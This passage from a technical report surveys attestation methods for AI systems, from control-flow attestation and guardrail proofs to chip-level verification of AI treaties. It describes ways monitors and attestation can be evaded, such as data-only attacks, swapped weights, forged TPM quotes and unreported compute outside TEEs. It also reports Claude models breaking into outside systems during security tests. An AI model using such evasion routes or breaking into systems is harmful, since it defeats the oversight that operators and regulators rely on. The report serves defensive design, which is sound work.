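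Here $N_i$ identifies the block and $H_0$ is 0. With the toy rule from the boot example, the log above gives 396. The same request gives 563 with one slice and 274 with two. If scans can have up to 500 slices, this tiny program has 2 × 500 = 1,000 valid paths, each with its own hash.

C-FLAT avoids this by measuring loops separately. It hashes one pass through the loop, counts the passes, and continues the main chain from the value it had before the loop. In simplified form, the main chain for the three-slice scan becomes 1, 2, 4, 5, which gives 563, and the evidence also includes a count of three for block 4. The verifier needs only two valid hashes, 563 for the full record and 515 for the record without the name.

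| What happens | Blocks in order | Hash | Passes | What the verifier can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised request | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 563 | 3 | Valid path |
| Unauthorised request | 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 515 | 3 | Valid path |
| Attacker makes block 3 jump to block 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 900 | 3 | No such path exists |
| Attacker changes the stored permission to "yes" | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 563 | 3 | Valid path, but wrong for this requester |
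| Attacker makes block 5 send another patient's result | 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 515 | 3 | Nothing looks wrong |

The verifier needs only the list of valid hashes to reject 900. It must also know that this requester wasn't authorised to catch the changed permission. The loop count helps only if the verifier knows how many slices the scan had. The verifier also needs an ordinary measurement of the program, because a record that block 2 ran doesn't show whether somebody has replaced the code in block 2.

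A control-flow graph can be too permissive if two parts of a program call the same function. The graph has an edge from the function back to each caller, so an attacker could enter the function from one caller and return to the other without leaving the graph. C-FLAT therefore matches each return with its call.

### From rewritten programs to tracing hardware

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a syringe pump's control program, which has 13,000 instructions and 332 control-flow edges. The program ran on a Raspberry Pi 2 with no operating system. They rewrote every branch instruction so that it first calls measuring code in TrustZone's secure world.

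The C-FLAT paper reports three attacks on the syringe pump. The first reused existing code to move the syringe without a request, which produced an unknown hash. The second changed the stored dose, and the loop count revealed how much liquid the pump had dispensed. The third altered the table that translates key presses, so that the program registered a key nobody had pressed. C-FLAT's evidence shows which key the program registered, but the verifier needs another source to know that nobody pressed it.

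Attestation added 1.2 seconds to the time the pump took to dispense 0.5 ml. At a typical rate this dose takes an hour, so the overhead was about 0.03%. The percentage is low because the pump dispenses slowly, whereas an inference server that keeps its processor busy has no idle time to run measuring code at every branch.

*LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017) moved the work into hardware. Its circuits follow the branches of a RISC-V processor without stalling it or requiring anyone to rewrite the program. However, they take up extra chip area, and an operator can't add them to a server that is already installed. Other designs use features that processors already have. *HPCCFA* (2026), for example, attests programs in protected enclaves using the processor's performance counters, which count events as a program runs.

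Most newer systems send the verifier a complete log instead of a single hash. An unknown hash shows that something went wrong but not what, and recovering the path from a hash becomes infeasible as the number of jumps grows, according to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026). An intruder who controls the device might refuse to send the log, so some designs pause the application until the verifier confirms that it has received and accepted the evidence.

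### Proof that a program ran to the end

A verifier may not need to know the exact path the program took. A fire department that relies on a remote smoke sensor, for example, mostly wants to know that the approved program ran from start to finish and produced this reading. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that proves this, called VAPE in that version and APEX in later papers.

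APEX adds a circuit to the TI MSP430, a microcontroller with 64 KB of addressable memory. The circuit controls a one-bit flag, EXEC, that no software can write:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and specifies where the program and its output are in memory.
2. When the processor reaches the program's first instruction, the circuit sets EXEC to 1.
3. The circuit sets EXEC back to 0 if anything interrupts the program, if the program exits before its last instruction, or if anything changes the program, the challenge or the finished output.
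4. Attestation code in read-only memory computes a keyed hash over the program, the output, the challenge and EXEC.
5. The verifier recomputes the keyed hash with EXEC set to 1 and compares the two.

Malware might run the program properly once, wait for a new challenge, and then request a proof without running the program again. This fails because writing the new challenge into memory sets EXEC to 0.

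The circuit doesn't slow the program, but computing the proof takes up to about 0.9 seconds for 8 KB of memory at 8 MHz. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used the circuit to build a fire sensor whose temperature and humidity readings come with proof that the approved code read them from the right hardware.

APEX proves that the specified program ran, but an attacker could still send an input that exploits a bug in the program and hijacks its control flow. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out this gap and adds control-flow attestation on top of APEX.

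The hospital wants to know whether the agreed model ran on last Tuesday's scan, and a proof of execution comes close to showing that. But APEX requires the program to run without interruption, and no other device may access memory directly while it runs. An inference server handles interrupts constantly and uses direct memory access to move data to its GPUs.

### Recording when memory last changed

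*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) presents RATA, which addresses malware that erases itself before the next check. Like APEX, it runs on the MSP430. A circuit monitors every write to program memory and records the latest one in a protected location, which the attestation covers. If malware alters the program on Monday and restores it on Tuesday, the program's contents look right on Wednesday, but the record shows a change since the previous check.

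One version of RATA records the time from a secure clock. Many small devices have no such clock, so the other version records the verifier's own challenge:

1. The verifier sends challenge 1, accepts the result, and notes when it arrived.
2. Malware changes the program and later restores it. The circuit remembers that a change occurred.
3. The verifier sends challenge 2. Because of the change, the circuit replaces the stored challenge with challenge 2 before the device computes its answer.
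4. The verifier sees challenge 2 where it expected challenge 1, and concludes that the program changed after the first check.

The device must confirm that each challenge comes from the verifier. Otherwise, malware could make its changes, then submit challenge 1 again and restore the old record.

RATA also makes most checks faster. If the record shows no change, the device can attest 32 bytes instead of the whole program, which takes about a tenth as long for a 4 KB program. The extra hardware is modest compared with full control-flow logging. The percentages below are increases over an ordinary MSP430, and those for APEX and RATA include the attestation hardware they build on:

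| Design | What it records | Extra logic | Extra registers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteHAX | Every control-flow transfer | About 100% | About 300% |
| APEX | Whether a program ran to the end | 16% | 6% |
| RATA with a clock | When program memory last changed | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| RATA without a clock | Whether program memory changed since an earlier check | 3.8% | 4.8% |

LiteHAX, a hardware system for control-flow attestation, would also need 150 KB of dedicated memory, more than twice what the MSP430 can address.

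RATA closes the time-of-check gap for code but not for data, and it doesn't record which instructions ran. It assumes that the processor executes code only from program memory. A server routinely loads libraries and generates code while it runs, so a similar record of code changes would be updated constantly for legitimate reasons.

### Extending the chain of trust into a running application

Services such as Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity already let phones prove that a genuine app started on an unmodified system, but they provide no evidence about what the app does next. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) proposes ARA, which puts a small protected area inside the running app.

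ARA relies on a new Arm feature, the Permission Overlay Extension. Each page of memory carries a label, and a processor register determines what the running code may do with pages of each label. Changing the register takes one instruction and doesn't involve the kernel, so a program can switch in and out of a protected area very quickly. ARA uses three labels, for its own code and data, for a small entry gate, and for the ordinary app. It starts like this:

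1. The phone's existing attestation service vouches for the operating system and for the app package, which includes ARA's loader.
2. The loader checks the hash of ARA's library and runs it. The library then checks the entry gate and the ordinary app code.
3. The library removes every instruction in the app that could change the permission register. It also installs a filter for requests to the kernel that might expose protected memory.
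4. The app starts, with no access to ARA except through the gate.

For control-flow attestation, a modified compiler inserts a call to ARA at each conditional branch, indirect jump and return. ARA saves the destination in a 1 MB protected buffer and adds the contents to a hash chain when the buffer is full. When a verifier requests evidence, ARA signs it with a key that the app can't read.

The gate needs an instruction that switches on ARA's permissions. An attacker who jumps straight to it gains nothing, because the code that follows goes directly to a fixed point in ARA, so the attacker's own code never runs with those permissions.

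ARA's evidence is reliable only if the kernel stays uncompromised after the phone's attestation service has checked it, and if ARA's own code has no exploitable bugs. The intruder in the 30-day example controls the kernel and could therefore read ARA's keys and forge its evidence. ARA would help against an intruder who has taken over only the inference program, which is often an earlier stage of the same attack.

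#### What the measurements show

No commercial device had the Arm feature yet, so Joia Neto and colleagues tested ARA on an emulator that supports the feature and on a real Cortex-A76 processor that doesn't. On the processor, they replaced each write to the permission register with a harmless write to another register, which should take similar time but provides no protection.

In the first test, ARA held the key for an encrypted video and decrypted it. This added 0.13 seconds for a 2 GB file on the real chip. Decrypting in a separate process, the usual way to isolate decryption, added 8 to 12 times as much.

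The second test logged the control flow of eight standard benchmark programs. The paper reports that ARA was 30 to 55 times faster than keeping the log in a separate process. The Python interpreter's benchmark, for example, took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with a separate process. The result for the SQLite database is doubtful, because the times printed for the real chip differ by less than a factor of five.

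A separate process is a weak baseline here because the program has to stop and wait for it at every logged jump. The paper doesn't report how long the same programs take without monitoring, so its results don't show how much control-flow attestation slows a program down. The tests also used single-threaded programs and timed only the logging, not the verifier's work.

### Log size and the verifier's work

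If a busy program makes 100 million recorded jumps per second on one processor core and each takes 8 bytes, the log grows by 800 MB per second, or about 69 TB per day. A server has many cores. Hashing the log reduces what the server sends, but the verifier then needs every valid hash. A program with 30 independent two-way branches has $2^{30}$ paths, or more than a billion.

A verifier with a complete log doesn't need a list of paths, because it can follow the log through the graph one jump at a time. But it needs an accurate graph, and nobody knows how to compute one reliably for complex programs. The graphs that practical tools produce include some jumps that should never happen, and an attacker can use those without leaving the graph. Ammar and colleagues say researchers have mostly neglected how a verifier should analyse the evidence. Most existing schemes target small, single-file programs,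 while inference software loads many separate libraries.

The operator can reduce the work by attesting only a critical part of a program, as Abera and colleagues did with the pump. On the hospital's server, the part that decides who may see a record would be a reasonable choice.

### Attacks that change only data

The last two rows of the five-block example are data-only attacks, which leave the code and the saved addresses unchanged. Changing the stored permission sends the program down a different valid path, so a well-informed verifier can detect it. If the attacker instead changes which patient's result is sent by block 5, the path stays the same. Abera and colleagues exclude such attacks from what C-FLAT can detect, and give a similar example in which an attacker redirects a pointer so that a program sends a private key instead of ordinary data.

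Attackers can also chain many small data changes to perform complicated computations along valid paths. Some later schemes therefore log a program's data inputs as well as its jumps, which reveals some direct changes to data. This makes the log even larger, and the verifier must know which values are legitimate.

This weakness is serious for AI models because their weights are data, and the processor usually multiplies them in the same order whatever their values. If the operator replaced the agreed model with a worse one of the same size and structure, the control flow could be identical. A malicious sentence in a referral letter would also be processed through the normal control flow. The verifier needs a measurement of the weights to detect a replaced model, and a record of the model's input to investigate the letter.

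### Code running on GPUs

Most of an AI model's work happens on the GPU, which control-flow attestation of the main processor doesn't cover. *WarpGuard* (2026), by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, mostly from NVIDIA, describes what it calls the first system to attest both together. It cites an earlier demonstration of return-oriented programming on a GPU, which shows that control flow can be hijacked there too.

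A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and logging each one separately would overwhelm its memory. But NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp execute the same instruction unless they take different paths at a branch. WarpGuard therefore makes one log entry for the whole warp.

The main processor also decides which program the GPU runs and with how many threads. In one of the paper's scenarios, a robot uses one model to detect obstacles, and an attacker substitutes another approved model that usually detects none. Each processor then follows a valid path, but the robot may hit something. WarpGuard detects the substitution by listing which GPU programs may run at each point in the main program, and with which settings. It identifies GPU programs by their contents, so it would probably miss a change to weights that a program loads as separate data.

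The researchers tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. They ran eight AI inference workloads, reported moderate overheads, and detected a reproduction of the earlier GPU attack. WarpGuard inserts its logging code while programs run, so it needs neither source code nor special hardware. Its security depends on the operating system, the GPU drivers and NVIDIA's supporting software being trustworthy, and it doesn't cover attacks that inject new code into the GPU's memory.

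Nobody appears to have demonstrated control-flow attestation on a server-scale AI workload, and WarpGuard is the closest published case. A large server would have several GPUs exchanging data, many requests in progress at once, and far more code to map. Some CPUs can record the branches they take with little delay, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no comparable feature that outsiders can use, so the logging must run in software alongside the model.

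## Recording what an AI workload did

The hospital may know that its server ran the approved software all month but not what that software did with its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The break-ins did not require tampering with the models, so hashes of their code and weights would still have matched the reference values.

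Closing this use gap requires action records, which are signed records of what a workload received, produced or did. These records are of little value unless the hospital also knows which model they describe.

### Measuring the model and its guardrails

An operator could hash a model's weights the way IMA hashes a program. Spina and colleagues advise against this because weight files can exceed 100 GB and would take too long to hash at startup. At 2 GB per second, hashing 100 GB takes 50 seconds, which is negligible for a server that runs for months but a long delay for one that starts a new virtual machine for every customer.

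Their alternative uses authenticated encryption, which adds a short tag to an encrypted file. The tag depends on the key and on every byte of the file, so decryption fails if somebody has changed anything. It works like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service.
2. The server attests to the key service, which releases the key if the result is good.
3. The server decrypts the weights, which it has to do anyway, and checks the tag.
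4. The server records a digest of the weights as attestation evidence.

Spina and colleagues say this gives the same assurance as hashing, which is true against an outsider. But anyone who holds the key can encrypt a different model and produce a valid tag for it. If the cloud company holds the key, the tag alone doesn't rule out that the company substituted a cheaper model. The framework also provides for the model's publisher to sign the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), and the hospital should ask for that signature too.

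Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a careless scheme for hashing a model's weights can give two very different models the same hash, even if nobody breaks the hash function. This can happen if the scheme doesn't fix the order in which it reads the weights, or if it hashes them before the server rounds them to fewer digits, as many servers do to save memory. A hash of the original file doesn't show how coarsely the weights were rounded.

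Guardrails are the filters and standing instructions meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. MITRE's framework hashes their configuration files when the server loads them. If developers write a guardrail into the program's code instead, the hash of the whole container image covers it, but a verifier can't tell a changed filter rule from any other update. The framework therefore recommends keeping guardrails in separate files. For models that look up documents before answering, it adds a signed list of approved sources, and the kernel reports or blocks connections to any others.

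Startup options and feature switches also need measuring. According to Gloria Z, Trail of Bits heavily emphasized unmeasured settings of this kind when it reviewed WhatsApp's private AI service. But Spina and colleagues say that infrastructure attestation largely cannot detect prompt injection or poisoned training data.

### Tying one request to a hardware report

These measurements are the same for every request. To tie a report to one request, the program can use the free field that attested TLS uses for a connection. Write $x$ for the request and $r$ for the response. The program computes

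$$d = H(x, r)$$

and the hardware signs $d$ together with the program's measurement $m$. The report then fits only this request and response.

The hardware doesn't check whether $d$ describes a real request. The verifier accepts $d$ because $m$ identifies the program, and anyone can read the program's published code to confirm that it hashes the data that actually passed through it.

#### Proof-of-Guardrail

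An AI agent on a messaging service may promise to run every answer through a safety filter, but its users can't see whether it does. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way for the agent's developer to prove it. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which runs in a TEE and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The developer then loads the agent itself, whose prompts stay private. For each response, the TEE can sign a document with these parts:

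| Part | Contents | What the user does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement $m$ | Hash of the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings | Compares it with a hash computed from the public code |
| Commitment $d$ | Hash of the request and response, or of the response alone | Hashes the conversation and compares |
| Signature and certificates | Signature by the TEE's key, with a chain leading to the platform's owner | Checks them with the owner's public certificate |

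The document contains nothing about the agent, so the developer can keep its design secret.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and an AWS Nitro Enclave as the TEE. In 210 attempts, they altered a line of the guardrail, a random byte of the document, or the response, and the user's check caught every one. This confirms that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but none of the attacks targeted a flaw in the wrapper.

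Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25–38% slower. Producing the document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because an enclave has to hold all its software in memory. Over 30 days, that raises the cost from about $7.50 to about $138, an increase that might matter to a hobbyist but would hardly affect a hospital.

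The design has several weaknesses:

- Nobody measures the agent. If the wrapper lets it run commands inside the enclave, it could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and no executable code.
- The guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through.
- In the experiments, the wrapper sent its safety checks to a model called Llama Guard on an outside service. The document therefore proves that the wrapper asked for a check. It doesn't prove which model the outside service ran.
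- The developer usually relays the conversation and can read it, so the system gives users no privacy from the developer.

#### Action evidence packages

An agent that changes medical records or books operations also needs a record of who allowed each action. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, calls such a record an action evidence package and combines it with a TPM quote. The agent's software writes the package, and the TPM signs the last two items in this table:

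| Field | What it can show |
| --- | --- |
| Action identifier | Which action the record describes |
| Authorising principal | Which person, delegated credential or policy allowed it |
| Inputs and tool calls | What the agent worked from and which tools it used |
| Outcome | What the agent reports as the result |
| Link to the previous record | Whether somebody has altered the earlier records |
| PCR values | What the machine started and, if the operator measures it, which model it loaded |
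| Hash of the outcome, with a nonce | That this quote belongs to this outcome and is recent |

A verifier then gives two verdicts, one on the action (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and one on the machine (attested, contested or expired). The design is meant to expose the combination "authorised, contested", in which the agent's own record looks in order but the TPM's values don't match the machine or model the operator claims to use.

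Sokolov tested four cases. A fresh quote from a machine in the right state counted as attested. A quote with a changed model measurement counted as contested, and an old quote with a new nonce counted as expired. The verifier also rejected a genuine quote that Sokolov had paired with a different outcome.

The experiment shows little more than that the parts work together. The TPM was a software emulator, the action was invented, and a made-up value was used in place of the model's hash. Sokolov put that value in PCR 3, which firmware on a real PC uses for the settings of add-on drivers, so a working system would need to use a different register. The paper gives no figures for speed or cost.

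A larger problem, which Thomas and colleagues encountered on Linux, is that the TPM can't identify which program requested a signature. An intruder who can send commands to the TPM could invent an outcome, hash it and get a genuine quote for the hash. Proof-of-Guardrail is stronger against this attack because the measured wrapper computes the hash inside the enclave.

#### Records that stop short of the event

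Suppose a guardrail decides to block an email containing a patient's notes. A signed record of that decision doesn't show that the email stayed unsent. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format that keeps four kinds of record apart:

| Record | In the email example | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | The guardrail decides to block the email | Whether the mail program got the order |
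| Control | The mail program reports that it got the order | Whether it obeyed |
| Execution | The mail program reports that it held the email back | Whether the email left some other way |
| Effect | The hospital's mail server reports that no such email left | Whether blocking it was right |

For actions that go ahead, the format includes a hash of the authorised action and a hash of the action the software reports carrying out. If an agent had permission to send one file but sent another, the two hashes should differ.

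Abak acknowledges that a program with a valid key can still sign a false report or leave an event out. If an independent witness signs the number of records so far and the hash of the latest one, nobody can later delete those records from the end of the log unnoticed. But the witness can't detect that an event was never logged. The format was still experimental in September 2026.

### Comparing an agent's actions with its job

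An agent's own records are a poor way to detect that somebody has hijacked the agent. AEGIS, the system that Li and colleagues built for agents on supercomputers, instead watches what the agent asks the kernel to do:

1. Before a job starts, someone writes a profile of what it needs. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. A template or a language model can supply a draft. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number.
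2. Small programs in the kernel record which files the agent opens, how much it reads and writes, where it connects, and which programs it starts.
3. Every second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, and raises an alert if one agent reads a file soon after another has written it, since two hijacked agents could pass data that way.

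On a real server, AEGIS typically took half a second to detect an attack. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is too little to leak a collection of scans, but enough to leak a 32-byte (256-bit) encryption key.

Li and colleagues also replayed their four attacks against other defences. A filter for outgoing data, a log of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four, and a detector that looked for odd behaviour in one agent at a time caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but in this replay it needed a list of known injection phrases to catch the attack that came through a compromised tool. The list is optional, and attackers can reword their phrases.

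The central verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Recording slows programs more if they mostly handle files, because it made opening a file 24% slower and reading one 28% slower in the worst case. In simulations with a mixed workload, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4% with 500.

AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action would still be consistent with this result.

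AEGIS can only catch behavior that its profile doesn't allow. If the profile lets an agent read a whole archive when it needs one folder, AEGIS will accept a run in which the agent steals files from the other folders. It also assumes that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler haven't been compromised, so it needs something like LKIM to check the kernel. AEGIS would work well for an inference server with a narrow job, since the hospital could list nearly everything the server should do.

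### Evidence for regulators and treaty partners

A regulator may want to know whether a company trained a model with more computing power than it declared. Rival countries might want to know the same about each other. In both cases, the inspected party owns the chips and won't hand over its models or data for checking.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split this into checking that declared work is what its owner says and checking that nobody has left work out. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a three-part study, examine what new hardware could do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The main options are:

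| Method | What it would prove | What exists | What somebody must build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload certificates | Which code, data and model produced a result | A limited open-source version | Certificates that cover everything a cluster does |
| Re-running samples | That declared work gives the declared results | Research protocols with limited testing | Better defences against forged declarations, and computers that both sides trust |
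| Operation counters | How much calculation a chip has done | Performance counters on existing chips | Counters that the chip's owner can't alter |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | That a workload followed agreed rules | A prototype that measures power use | A monitoring processor and a sealed enclosure for AI chips |

#### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a statement signed by the chips, for example that a certain model came from certain training code and data. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that companies such as Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing. Keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software that loads first, and a temporary key signs the code and data that load later. An auditor with the full logs can check what ran.

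This doesn't stop a developer from doing other work without a certificate. Baker and colleagues therefore want secure boot to force every chip to run system software that issues certificates for all the chip's work. The developer would declare where in memory the weights and data are, and the system software would check this against what the chips do.

Each chip could count its certificates with a counter that nobody can turn back, which would reveal whether any were missing. If the count is 500 and the developer hands over 499 certificates, one is missing. The certificates could also state how many GPU-hours they cover. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs running for 30 days has 720,000 GPU-hours, so certificates for 700,000 would leave 20,000 unexplained.

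The hardest part is recognising a disguised model. A developer could encode forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output. The developer could also connect chips that issue no certificates to a cluster of chips that do. To prevent this, the chips would have to check each other before exchanging data. Baker and colleagues list checking disguised workloads as an open research problem.

#### Re-running a sample of the work

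A verifier can also repeat some of the work on a computer that both sides trust. For training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether this produces the next checkpoint. For inference, the verifier re-runs randomly chosen requests.

If the developer falsified a fraction $p$ of the segments, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one of them is

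$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a developer could join the records of two training runs and present them as one, which would make only the segment at the join false. If there are 10,000 segments, 300 checks have a 3% chance of including it. Tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, work better against this.

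A developer can also write code whose results reproduce perfectly but that doesn't really train a model. The "training data" might secretly contain the finished weights, which the code copies into place. For inference, the declared code might switch to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences, including starting from random weights, shuffling the data in an order the developer can't choose, and checking that each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw last. Shuffling doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have done little testing of these defences and that new attacks may get past them.

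Honest work may not reproduce exactly either. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary between runs. Language models also choose many of their words at random. Sokolov points out that repeating an answer exactly would require a record of the random-number generator's state and a fixed order of calculation. Otherwise the verifier has to accept approximate matches, which makes some cheating possible.

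#### Operation counters

Some laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's threshold for additional duties is $10^{25}$ operations, and regulators currently depend on developers to report how much they used. Regulators could check those reports with a counter on the chip.

NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest place to start but the weakest against a determined cheat, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them. Another design spreads small security blocks across the chip, and each block stops working when its allowance runs out. Each block would need under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

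Ansari rates tamper-resistant counting of operations as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. A count also doesn't show what the operations were for. A company could report a large training run as ordinary customer traffic, so a regulator would also need certificates or re-runs of the workload.

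#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. The processor would monitor the chip's work, check it against agreed rules, and sign a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model or data. The parties could change the rules only if enough of them approved.

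In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. Developers would declare each calculation and transfer, and the processor would recompute a random sample of the results to see whether they match. One chip might produce only 10 KB of declarations per second, but 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB per second. No single device could store the whole record for long, so the processors would have to share the checking.

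Building this into new AI chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time for older chips to fall out of use in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour replacing the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers and could come from another manufacturer. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. That looks very optimistic, because in April 2026 Ansari still described it as an open question how much routing all data through such a processor would reduce performance.

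The enclosure is another obstacle. Companies already sell sealed security processors that respond to tampering, but AI chips give off far more heat and need regular maintenance. If inspectors can visit, an enclosure that only reveals tampering would be enough to check past work. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure would have to disable the chip if opened. Whoever controlled that function could threaten another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

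### Whether regulators can rely on TEEs

Most of the new hardware is years away, but cloud companies already rent out TEEs. Gloria Z argues that regulators could use them to prevent misuse without mass surveillance. A law could require every request to pass an approved safety filter inside a TEE. An inspector would check the attestation and the filter's code without needing to read anyone's conversations. Several companies already sell private AI services that let customers check attestation, so they have commercial reasons to fix many of the same problems.

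The objections are serious, and Gloria Z sets out most of them:

- **Physical access.** Under a treaty, the suspected cheat owns the building and can take as long as it likes to extract a chip's keys.
- **Privacy.** TEEs can leak information through timing, memory access patterns and performance counters. Regulators might want those same counters to measure how much work a chip did, so better accounting can mean less privacy.
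- **Vendor trust.** A company that certifies the keys in its chips could also certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, and that company may be based in one of the rival countries.
- **Work outside the TEE.** A machine can run an approved virtual machine beside another that breaks the rules, and neither can see the other.

Even a small amount of hidden work adds up. If 10,000 GPUs each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and 1% of that work goes unreported, the hidden part reaches $10^{24}$ operations in 116 days. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which ran the fellowship behind Gloria Z's article, sets its strict threshold at $10^{24}$ operations.

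Gloria Z considers most of these problems fixable and is most hopeful about chips with open designs that anyone can inspect. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about existing AI chips. They report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. They also warn that fixing hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of chips. They would combine on-chip evidence with devices outside the chips, such as network taps and power meters, and with whistleblower programmes, which need almost no new technology.

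TEEs are probably good enough to start with for a regulator supervising companies in its own country, because a company that made a major effort to break its own chips would find it hard to hide this from its staff and the authorities. A government could order such an effort and keep it secret, so a treaty between rivals can't yet rest on TEEs alone. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction between companies and governments.

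### A check that ran and a check that works

A perfect record that a safety check ran does not show how often the check is wrong. Jin and colleagues measured this for the two guardrails in their experiments. Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. The other 46% would pass and could carry a valid Proof-of-Guardrail. Of the messages it flagged, 41% were safe. The fact-checking tool caught 81% of the false answers. The researchers warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

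One suggestion is that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends. This helps people who can't judge a filter themselves, but a developer can still look for answers that a recommended filter misses.

Treaties have the same problem on a larger scale. Hardware could prove that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test for dangerous abilities, but Baker and colleagues note that somebody must separately establish whether such a rule addresses the danger that led to the treaty.

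A guardrail's error rate also depends on the text it classifies. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a public collection of toxic and harmless chat messages, and its error rate might be higher or lower on referral letters. The hospital should ask for error rates on medical text like its own, along with proof that the guardrail ran.

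## Setting check intervals, handling silence and withdrawing access

Run-time evidence protects the hospital only if somebody collects it often enough and acts on it. The operator must decide how often to check a server, what to assume when it stops reporting, and how to cut it off when it fails a check. MITRE's framework for continuous remote attestation, by Spina and colleagues, recommends specific figures for these decisions, so the operator can calculate how long a compromised server could keep its access.

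MITRE wrote the framework with Fr0ntierX, which makes a confidential computing platform called Polaris, and Invary, which sells kernel checks. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises those checks as an implementation of the framework's runtime layer. Invary benefits from a framework that calls for frequent kernel checks, so a buyer should examine the framework's reasoning before adopting its figures.

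MITRE (2026) released the draft, version 0.9.6 dated May 2026, for public review on 16 July. Comments closed on 31 August and a revision will follow, according to the project's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*. No later version appears to have come out. The design is also largely untested, and MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) lists testing the defences on a working implementation as future work.

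### Roles, layers and verdicts

The framework divides the work among six roles:

| Role | Job | Example for the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target machine | Runs the workload in a TEE | The inference server's virtual machine |
| Measurement gatherer | Collects evidence from the target machine | IMA and a kernel checker |
| Reference gatherer | Fetches the expected values | A program that downloads vendors' signed manifests |
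| Appraiser | Compares the two and reaches a verdict | A service inside the virtual machine |
| Publisher | Signs the verdicts and sends them out | A service inside a TEE |
| Enterprise validator | Acts on the verdicts | The hospital's key service |

In the terms of RFC 9334, the appraiser does the verifier's job and the enterprise validator is the relying party.

The appraiser judges three layers of evidence separately:

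| Layer | What it covers | When the evidence is mainly collected | Possible verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Genuine TEE, firmware versions, debugging off | At boot | PASS, FAIL |
| Image | Kernel, containers, model files | At boot and when containers start or stop | PASS, FAIL |
| Runtime | Kernel integrity and program behaviour | Every 60 seconds by default | PASS, ALERT, FAIL |

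If any layer gives a FAIL, the whole machine fails and loses access. If no layer fails but at least one gives an ALERT, the overall verdict is ALERT. A server with eight GPUs fails if any one of them fails.

An ALERT leaves the server's access in place so that operators can learn what a program normally does before they start withdrawing access for deviations. But a server that stays in this learning mode could report an intruder's new network connection as an ALERT every minute and still keep its keys. The operator should set a date for learning mode to end.

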